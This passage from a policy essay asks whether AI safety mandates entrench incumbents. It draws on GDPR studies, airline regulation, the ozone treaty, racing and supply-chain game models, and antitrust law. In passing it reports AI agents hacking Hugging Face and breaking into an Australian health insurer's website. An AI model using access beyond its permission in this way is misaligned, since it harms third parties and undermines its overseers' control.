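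Small vendors may have recovered because websites stopped taking the law seriously. The rule's effect on tracking faded at the same time as the vendors recovered. European regulators fined nobody over these website practices until the end of 2020, and in 2018 many sites loaded trackers before visitors had agreed to anything. If lax compliance explains the recovery, then the recovery is weak evidence that a mandate the government enforces would harm competition only temporarily. The change lasted in advertising, where sites had most reason to expect a fine, which fits this explanation. But growth in the industry could also explain much of the rebound.

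### Did a third of apps disappear?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) makes a much larger claim about the GDPR. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The store held about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps then fell by 47%.

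The apps that left had few users, together averaging 3.3% of the market. Janßen and colleagues were more worried about apps that developers never launched, since nobody can tell in advance which app will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as entry overall. From this they estimated that consumers' long-run benefit from the app market would fall by about a third, not counting any value of privacy.

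The figure for departures is open to serious doubt because Google was clearing out its store at the time, as a critique published by the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was also removing copycat apps and apps without privacy policies. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, showed no comparable drop.

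Janßen and colleagues compared apps by developers inside and outside the EU. Of the apps by EU developers, 42% left within a year of the law, while the figures for Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan ranged from 38% to 50%. The researchers took this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers worldwide. A worldwide clean-up by Google would also explain the pattern, without assuming that developers in countries such as Japan withdrew apps because of a European law. Apps that asked for sensitive data left about twice as often in the first quarter as apps that did not, which fits the GDPR explanation, although Google's rules on privacy policies would also have removed such apps first.

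The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because entry to Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 said they had decided not to release one. The law probably did discourage some small developers, but it is unclear how many or for how long. Janßen and colleagues cite a count of about 60,000 new apps a quarter in Google's store in 2020, whereas a count reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 114,800 a month, nearly six times the rate.

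The GDPR improved privacy modestly in this market. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the law to about 44% afterwards, and part of that decline had begun earlier.

App developers are a poor comparison for frontier AI companies. Google charges $25 to register, and a hobbyist can write an app in a few weekends, so a lawyer's fee can easily exceed all the project's other costs. The comparison is better for the thousands of firms and volunteers who adapt existing AI models, but it is still imperfect. Besides adding compliance costs, the GDPR restricted targeted advertising, and over two-thirds of app revenue came from advertising, whereas a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities does not take away the developer's main source of income.

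### A study that found little harm

Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022), in *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, had an imperfect comparison group. They followed 909 large and small news and media websites in the EU and the United States, with some measures running from April 2017 to November 2019. The industry had warned that limits on tracking would deprive such sites of advertising money. The researchers visited each site from both European and American addresses to see whether it treated European visitors differently, and compared how the EU and US sites changed over time.

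Lefrere and colleagues found no difference in the rate at which European and American sites closed. European sites published as much new material relative to American ones as before, kept their place in traffic rankings and did not turn to paywalls more often. The only measurable loss was a small drop in pages viewed per visitor. They also saw concentration among tracking companies rise after May 2018, as Johnson's team had, and then saw many trackers return to the market some months later.

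American sites with European readers also had to obey the GDPR, so comparing the two groups could miss harm that both suffered. The study also covered fewer than a thousand sites, few of which closed, so it could miss a small effect on survival. Still, it would have shown if the GDPR had ruined small publishers on the scale the industry had predicted.

The reason for the mild result matters for AI. In their 2022 draft, Lefrere and colleagues wrote that sites which depended on European readers either made little measurable change or went back to collecting data after a few months. In the version published in 2026, they gave more credit to compliance, because European sites had cut tracking and asked for consent more often than American ones and had still kept their audiences. If the later account is right, a firm can obey a demanding rule without losing its business, but if the earlier one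 is closer to the truth, the sites survived partly because the rule required little of them in practice.

### Airlines: asking whether a newcomer is needed or whether it is safe

Stigler's example of entry control, the Civil Aeronautics Board, is also the standard one in the AI debate. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson opens his column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) by noting that the Board approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years, and he treats Anthropic's proposals as the same practice. But most of what he criticises is transparency and outside auditing, which are quite different from the Board's control over entry.

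An airline that wanted to fly between states had to persuade the Civil Aeronautics Board that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. Existing airlines could argue at the hearing that passengers already had enough flights. The Board also controlled fares, so a newcomer could not simply offer lower ones. A Senate subcommittee found that the Board received 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974 and granted none.

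Safety regulation was separate. From 1958 the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified airlines, aircraft and pilots. An airline applying for certification had to show that it had suitable manuals, trained crews and proper maintenance, and it had to make test flights while inspectors watched, but it did not have to show a need for another airline.

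Airlines that flew within a single state offer a rough comparison. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas were outside the Board's authority but had to meet federal safety rules. In the mid-1970s they charged roughly half what airlines regulated by the Board charged on interstate routes of similar length. Good weather and busy routes explain some of the difference, and both states had their own, looser economic controls. Even so, these airlines entered, grew and undercut the incumbents while subject to the same safety inspectors.

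Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. The Civil Aeronautics Board lost its power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and it closed at the end of 1984. Airlines still needed a safety certificate from the FAA throughout. Midway Airlines, New York Air, People Express and America West began flying within about five years of the Act, and fares fell after adjusting for inflation. The fatal accident rate also kept falling, so the safety rules still worked in a more competitive market.

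Many new firms can therefore enter a market that has a binding minimum standard, whereas limiting the number of competitors can stop entry altogether. The safety certificate may still have kept some airlines out, but it was compulsory both before and after 1978, so nobody observed how many more would have started without it. Despite open entry, most of the newcomers of the early 1980s failed or merged, and four airlines now carry most domestic passengers. The usual explanations are the incumbents' hub airports, loyalty schemes and landing slots, none of which came from safety regulation.

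A minimum safety standard also needs a regulator that inspects new companies closely. In 1996, a plane flown by ValuJet, a fast-growing, low-fare airline founded after deregulation, crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA had let ValuJet enter the market easily. Federal investigators blamed the crash on the airline, its maintenance contractor and the FAA's weak supervision.

An agency enforcing an AI law would resemble the FAA if it could refuse permission only because a model is dangerous or its safeguards are inadequate. It would resemble the Civil Aeronautics Board if it could also consider whether the country needs another frontier developer, or if established developers could object to a newcomer's application on commercial grounds. As Amodei describes it, his proposal to block unsafe models resembles the FAA's approach. But a capability threshold that only the incumbents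 had ever passed could still keep newcomers out, as the Board did.

The analogy between airlines and AI developers is also weaker than it looks, because an airline buys or leases an aircraft that its manufacturer has already had approved. The AI companies that most resemble airlines are those that build services on someone else's approved model. A frontier developer designs the product, so it is closer to Boeing, and large passenger jets come almost entirely from Boeing and Airbus. It is hard to blame certification for that, since designing a jet costs billions in any case. Canada's Bombardier spent several billion dollars developing its C Series and obtained the safety approvals, but it ran short of money and customers and gave up control of the programme to Airbus in 2018. A new frontier developer is also more likely to fail for those reasons than to be kept out by an approval requirement.

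### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the examples so far, rules that helped incumbents hurt customers or rivals. But a dominant company also supported a rule to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and that rule helped both the company and the public.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy ozone. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, spent the next decade disputing the need for further limits. But in 1986 it backed an international cap. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining, DuPont promised to stop making them.

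DuPont had a commercial reason to switch. CFCs were cheap commodities that many companies could make, whereas the replacements needed costly research and would sell for several times the price. Customers would not pay that while CFCs remained legal. A ban would replace a low-profit business with a market for new chemicals in which DuPont was among the leaders. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe made this case in a 1997 article, "There's Money in the Air". DuPont probably had other motives too. The scientific evidence was getting stronger, and there was a real prospect that the United States would act alone, which would have left foreign producers free to sell what DuPont could not.

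The treaty achieved its aim, whatever the motives behind it. Later amendments turned the cut into a near-total ban. In 2022, a United Nations-backed scientific panel expected ozone to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the industry's first replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

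The rule also created unnecessary profits for existing producers. The EPA divided the shrinking right to produce CFCs among companies according to their 1986 output, so newcomers got nothing. As the supply shrank, prices could rise well above costs. Congress responded by taxing ozone-depleting chemicals from 1990, which took part of the gain for the public. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and a fund to help their factories convert. These measures reduced the leading firms' advantage while still protecting the ozone layer.

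AI companies could be in DuPont's position if they sell safety tools, or models that already meet a proposed standard. But the ozone negotiators knew which chemicals did the damage and could check compliance by counting tons, so outsiders could see whether the rule DuPont wanted was also the one needed to protect the ozone layer. Legislators don't yet have a comparable measure of how much a given test or waiting period reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, which makes an incumbent's preferred standard harder to judge.

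### How far the record carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR studies draw on thousands of websites and millions of apps, but very few companies can pay to train a frontier model. If a safety mandate deterred one of them, no statistical method could reliably separate the effect of the law from that company's bad luck or bad management. Yet losing one serious competitor could matter more to customers than losing a million little-used apps. Evidence about the frontier will have to come from particular decisions, such as an investor who withdraws or a company that delays a model and says why.

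Compliance costs as a share of entry costs also differ between cement and AI. The cement industry estimated that the extra certification cost 3% to 5% as much as entering the market. The same amount would be a much smaller share of a frontier training budget, but it could be a much larger share of what a small firm spends on adapting an existing model. On cost alone, the record gives more reason to worry about smaller firms that a law covers by accident than about the next challenger at the frontier. Delay could make the frontier challenger the greater concern, since a large developer has more money tied up while it waits.

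Penalties can also affect competition. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors. They suspected this was because the fine depended on worldwide revenue, while the benefit of serving Europeans depended on how many visited. An AI law with the same kind of fine could lead a foreign developer with few local customers to leave the market, and the companies already strong there would have one fewer competitor.

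Most of the costs of an AI mandate would be new, and nobody has a reliable price for a full outside audit of a frontier model. Early estimates may prove too high if specialised suppliers appear and spread the cost of compliance over many clients. This began to happen under the GDPR, where the use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled in a little over six months, though from a very low base. The vendor market also became much more concentrated, with its concentration index rising from about 3,800 to almost 6,000. A newcomer in AI might therefore be able to buy compliance services easily, but from only one or two firms.

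## Why might safety at AI companies need a binding rule?

A safety mandate that keeps out even one competitor has a downside for the public, and it has no benefit if companies would have taken the same precautions anyway. Supporters of mandates say companies would not, because a careful company faces a competitive penalty, losing customers, time or funding to rivals that skip the precaution. They therefore propose a binding floor, a minimum safety standard that every covered developer must meet by law and may exceed. Their argument applies even if every company would prefer to be careful.

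### Why rivals might skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

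Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, but makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. With n teams, the two effects balance at

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of being the winner whose AI might fail, so the added danger counts for less in its decision. If enmity falls to 0.5, the two teams take full precautions.

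When the teams do know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. The closer the second team is, the fewer precautions the leader takes. In the two-team example, knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

In the model, the danger also falls in most cases as the number of teams falls, so Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. Critics of the leading labs fear this kind of consolidation. A binding minimum safety level could lower the risk without removing a competitor. If a law required a level of at least 0.9 in the two-team example, both teams would choose exactly 0.9 and each would still win half the time. The risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45.

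These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model assumes a race with a single finish line and one prize, whereas AI companies have released one system after another for years. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, considered an endless race in which companies compete to stay ahead. They thought the same pressure could arise if being first brought at least a moderate advantage. Being first may not bring that much advantage, because a company that comes later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If coming second is only a small disadvantage, companies have much less reason to cut corners.

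Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not keep cutting back on safety to get ahead of each other. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make companies in older industries pay for unsafe products. They expected all three to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

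### A game with two labs

A hypothetical game between two labs shows what a law would have to change. Each lab chooses either to be careful or to cut corners, and higher numbers mean a better outcome for that lab.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| Lab A cuts corners | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

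If B is careful, A gets 8 by cutting corners and 6 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 4 by doing the same and 2 by being careful. Cutting corners is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 4, when they could each have had 6 by being careful. Trusting B doesn't change A's choice. If A believes that B will be careful with probability p, A expects 2 + 4p from being careful and 4 + 4p from cutting corners, which is always 2 more.

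Now suppose a government fines labs that cut corners, and the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is 3. Cutting corners then brings 5 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, while care still brings 6 and 2. Both labs therefore choose care and get 6 each, and neither pays a fine. Any expected penalty above 2 is enough to make care the better choice, so if inspectors catch only one breach in four, the fine must exceed 8. With an expected penalty of 1, both labs would still cut corners and end up with 3 each, so the law would leave them worse off without improving safety.

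If a law bound only lab A, lab B would cut corners and take 8, leaving A with 2. That is worse for A than having no law. A company can therefore ask for a rule that it is unwilling to follow in full by itself without contradicting itself. Anthropic does this when it proposes a longer waiting period for the industry than it has adopted.

Both labs gain from a law that binds both, but companies in a cartel also gain when they agree to stop undercutting each other. Askell and colleagues pointed out that a price war is also a collective-action problem for the companies in it, because each acts in its own interest and all of them lose. Governments rightly forbid companies to end a price war by agreement, since customers benefit from it. The case for a safety floor rests on harm to people outside the two labs, whom the table leaves out. If cutting corners did them no harm, the labs' shared gain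 of 4 would be no reason to pass a law.

The labs might also stay careful without a law if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other cuts corners, and then cuts corners for good. A lab that cheats gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it can expect to gain nothing by cheating if there is always at least an even chance of another round. But this works only if each lab can see what the other is doing, which is difficult when the most important precautions concern unreleased models. Askell and colleagues added that very rapid progress would make the game more like a single round, because a lab that got far enough ahead would no longer need to fear retaliation.

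### What the companies have done

The companies' own safety policies contain evidence for the argument. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. But in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs its tests for severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

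Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the revised policy, Anthropic no longer promised to do this regardless of its competitors. The new version also separated the precautions Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry.

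A company that is allowed to weaken a safeguard has not necessarily done so. OpenAI's clause also resembles the threat of retaliation that can keep both labs careful in a repeated game. But a company would have little need for such a clause if it expected to lose nothing by being careful.

Employees have also described this pressure. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July 2026, senior staff at several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times account in which OpenAI employees warned managers that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, in July,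 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The episode is consistent with the race argument but doesn't confirm it, because a company can set itself a tight schedule for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

Read strictly, the two-lab game predicts that no company will ever slow down alone. Counterexamples include OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's pre-training delay. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic also pushed back its release schedule for frontier models. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

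He also describes a force that works against the race, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this a few times. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. The mechanism is still plausible, since the labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about safety.

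The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves more room for such behaviour than the two-lab game. Suppose only one team in their two-team race commits to a safety level of 0.9. The other team's best reply is about 0.75, well above the 0.5 it would choose if neither team had committed, because it no longer has to outrun a careless rival. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%. The committed team wins only 36% of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.33 because far fewer of its wins end in disaster. Its rival's payoff rises further, to about 0.48, so each team would rather the other made the commitment.

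The companies' conduct fits this weaker form of the argument better. A lab that has a lead or strongly fears disaster will accept some delay on its own, but less than it would if its rivals had to delay too. A binding minimum standard would then add to the precautions companies already take. How much it would add depends on how much a company can slow down before it loses its lead, which outsiders cannot measure.

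### The White House accord

A law looked unlikely in September 2026, at the time of Amodei's first essay on pacing. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", while Congress was in no hurry to act. The government preferred voluntary arrangements. A June executive order had asked companies for early access to their models, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that the period for this optional review was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version.

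On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
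2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

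The accord lacks the penalty that would make care the better choice in a single round of the two-lab game. It also does little to help labs watch each other over many rounds, because each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits. Görgen objected that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. A signatory that cut corners might therefore go unnoticed by both its rivals and the government.

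The accord could still work if labs gain less from cheating than they do in the game. Suppose customers avoid careless labs, so that a lab that cuts corners against a careful rival gets 5 instead of 8. A lab then does best by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds. The accord's public signatures and regular meetings might give it that confidence.

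Self-regulation has a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues compared Responsible Care, run by the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of their owners. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because the federal nuclear regulator monitors it and can punish companies. That oversight makes it a poor precedent for an accord with no regulator.

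Voluntary arrangements can also favour the leading companies. In August 2026 the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy. A legislature normally publishes a bill before voting on it, so a small developer can at least read the text and object.

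### Why the labs cannot simply agree among themselves

If every lab would be better off with a common standard, the labs could in principle sign a contract with penalties for breaking it. In the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society argued that it had forbidden engineers to compete on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private group could not overrule that decision.

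On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that they did so mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

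The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements do not necessarily amount to one. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing its own work for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation either. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between the largest companies controlled its safety.

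American law protects requests of that kind very broadly. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. Competitors can therefore lobby together for a rule, even one intended to damage their rivals, while a private agreement between them to be careful might be illegal. A lab that sincerely wants a common standard and a lab that wants to shut out newcomers have the same legal reason to go to the government. So a company's decision to ask for a mandate instead of organising a private pact is poor evidence of its motives.

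Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, suggesting that the government mediate talks between the labs, or at least enable them by granting a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. Each has a point. A lab can test its own models and publish its methods without permission, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with competitors on how fast to release models.

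An antitrust waiver could take effect sooner than a detailed law, and the companies could adjust their agreement as they learned more. But it would let the leading companies decide together how fast to compete, without giving anyone else a say, and newcomers would have good reason to fear the result. It might not protect the companies either, because even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue for three times their losses unless Congress changed the law. With a binding floor, the companies would not need an agreement, since each would be obeying the law.

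### When a weak rule makes products less safe

The two labs in the game compete, but much of the AI industry is a supply chain, in which one company makes a general model and another adapts it for, say, hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models such a chain and finds that the effect of a safety law depends on which of the two companies it binds.

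In their model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the general developer (the generalist), the adapting firm (the specialist) or both. The two firms then agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist builds the AI model to some level of safety, the specialist adds more, and each pays for its own contribution. If either walks away, both get nothing. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so large improvements by one firm are disproportionately expensive.

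In the table, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the firms split equally. The first and last rows are Laufer and colleagues' worked example, and the other two follow from their formulas.

| Legal minimum | Safety after the generalist's work | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
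| 0.50 for the generalist only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the generalist and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.40 for the specialist makes the product less safe than the 0.50 it would reach without any rule. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 regardless, so it stops spending on safety and leaves the specialist to do all the safety work. With an equal split of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires.

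The weak rule also moves profit from the specialist to the generalist. If the firms can renegotiate their shares after the rule is announced, the result can be even more lopsided. In an example with a minimum of 0.49 and shares that maximise the firms' combined profit, the generalist's earnings nearly double to 0.37 and the specialist earns nothing. A large developer could therefore profit from a law that regulates only the uses of AI, not the underlying models, even though such a law might look like a defeat for both the developer's critics and its safety advocates.

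With minimums of 0.50 and 1.00, both firms earn more than they would without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. They could not reach this result through promises alone. Once the generalist had built its model to 0.50, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1.00. The generalist would foresee this and spend less from the start. A law that holds both firms to the minimums makes their promises credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggested this as one reason companies openly call for regulation.

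A stricter rule is not always better in the model. If the minimums doubled again, to 1 and 2, neither firm would make any profit, and with any higher minimums they would not build the product. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders and competition between generalists, and it assumes that a regulator can measure safety on a single scale and always catches a breach. The model is better evidence about where a rule should apply than about how strict it should be.

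### Could something other than a mandate do the job?

The penalty of more than 2 in the two-lab game need not come from a regulator. A court could impose it through damages, an insurer through higher premiums, or customers by taking their business elsewhere. Liability especially appeals to anyone worried about capture, because legislators do not have to choose the right precautions, so there is no list of precautions for the leading companies to write. AI developers already face the threat of liability. Görgen mentions that a legal advocacy organisation sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the attack on Hugging Face.

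Legal liability works best for harms that are common, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the other $900 billion hardly affects its decisions. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. Courts also act after the event, which is too late if the harm is irreversible, and Askell and colleagues doubted that courts could keep up with very rapid progress. Liability may well be enough for ordinary accidents, such as a faulty medical summary, so the case for a binding minimum standard is strongest for disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible.

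A safety failure can hurt a company's reputation only if customers hear about it. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health insurer, and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Requiring companies to disclose incidents might therefore strengthen the pressure from reputation and liability, at much less cost to small firms than requiring them to pass tests, and legislators could reasonably try it first. Disclosure would not be enough if the main danger came from a single accident that nobody had seen before.

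Critics also warn that companies may treat a legal minimum as the most they need to do. A company that once took extra precautions to reassure customers may stop when it can advertise that it meets the federal standard, and its lawyers may advise against doing anything the law does not require. The generalist in the backfiring model similarly leaves safety to the specialist. But Laufer and colleagues found that firms exceeded the legal minimum in simulations where work on safety also made work on performance cheaper.

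The danger is greatest when a standard is low or slow to change, or when meeting it is a complete defence in court. Regulators may also choose the wrong precautions. If the law requires an expensive test that detects little, companies have less time and money for tests that detect more. Letting officials revise the minimum standard, and keeping companies liable for harm they could have prevented, would reduce these problems but make the rules harder for newcomers to plan for.

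### Whom does the argument require the law to bind?

A careful lab loses only to competitors that can take its customers, investors or lead. The race argument therefore supports binding those competitors but not, by itself, every developer. For example, a firm that adapts Claude to sort a bank's invoices is Anthropic's customer rather than its competitor, and a university group with a small model for identifying birds takes no business from OpenAI, however few safety tests it runs.

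Even a developer a year behind the leaders could win many of their customers with a cheap model that is good enough for most work, particularly if it saves money by skipping tests. A company can also grow into a serious competitor because it is exempt. The law would have to cover such a company before it could take much business from careful labs, and legislators may find it hard to predict when that will be.

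Other arguments could justify wider coverage. A small model that helps people make a pathogen is dangerous whether or not it sells, and the economic model in which regulation can backfire gives a reason to regulate specialists as well as generalists. But in the example above, a rule on the generalist alone raised safety from 0.50 to 0.75 and also increased the specialist's profit, so legislators who want to spare small firms that adapt models need not fear that such a rule will backfire.

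Developers abroad limit what any national law can do. A government can bind foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU did with the GDPR, but not those that compete with its own companies only in other markets. Against an unbound foreign rival, a domestic lab may be in the position of the lab that gets 2. Amodei's plan relies on export controls and coordination with China to reduce this problem, but Congress can't guarantee either by passing a safety mandate.

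Among developers the law can reach, narrow coverage would also make it harder to use the race argument as a cover for shutting out competitors. In the earlier example with two incumbents and one entrant, the incumbents lost money when the rule exempted the entrant. A leading lab worried only about the race should still accept an exemption for any developer too small or too specialised to take its customers. If it asks for a law that covers those developers too, it needs a different justification.

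## Do AI companies lobby for strict rules or weak ones?

A leading lab may ask for a law because it fears its rivals will be careless or because it fears competition from their products, and its public arguments would sound much the same either way. Its lobbying is better evidence of its motive, because lobbying concerns particular clauses. Firms seeking classic capture should back costly rules that also cover small rivals. Firms seeking corrosive capture should ask for weak duties, exemptions and preemption (a federal law overriding state laws). Firms sincerely worried about the danger should accept rules that are strictest for themselves.

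| Motive | Duties on leading developers | Small rivals | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic capture | Costly, but affordable for the leaders | Must comply too | Useful if newcomers find them expensive |
| Corrosive capture | Light, vague or hard to enforce | Exempt, if the firm can use the exemption itself | Federal law overrides them |
| Sincere concern | Strict, even where the firm would have to change its ways | Must comply only if their models are dangerous | May go beyond the federal minimum |

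The predictions overlap. A sincere company may back a weak bill because a stronger one would fail, and a cynical company can give the same explanation. Dickinson (2026) predicts in *Law Proofing the Future* that "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" will shape the rules meant to constrain them. This prediction fits both kinds of capture, because a firm can shape a rule to burden others more or itself less.

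### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Most lobbying is private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had watched it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They found experts through government and civil society institutions, published lists of AI policy specialists, Google searches and referrals, and sought a range of backgrounds and ideologies. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people at American, European and British think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models.

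The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers drew up categories for the answers, the other two sorted the transcripts independently, and the first two settled any disagreements.

Experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which industry funding or computing power steers research, and nine mentioned companies' control over what information they release. Only four considered donations and gifts important at the time. As examples of agenda-setting, experts cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023, which may have led officials to think of regulation in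 the companies' terms.

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. They said companies might get this outcome by seeking exemptions for themselves, arguing for self-regulation, or trying to shift duties from the developers of general models to the firms that deploy them. The backfiring model shows why a developer of general models might want to shift duties to those firms.

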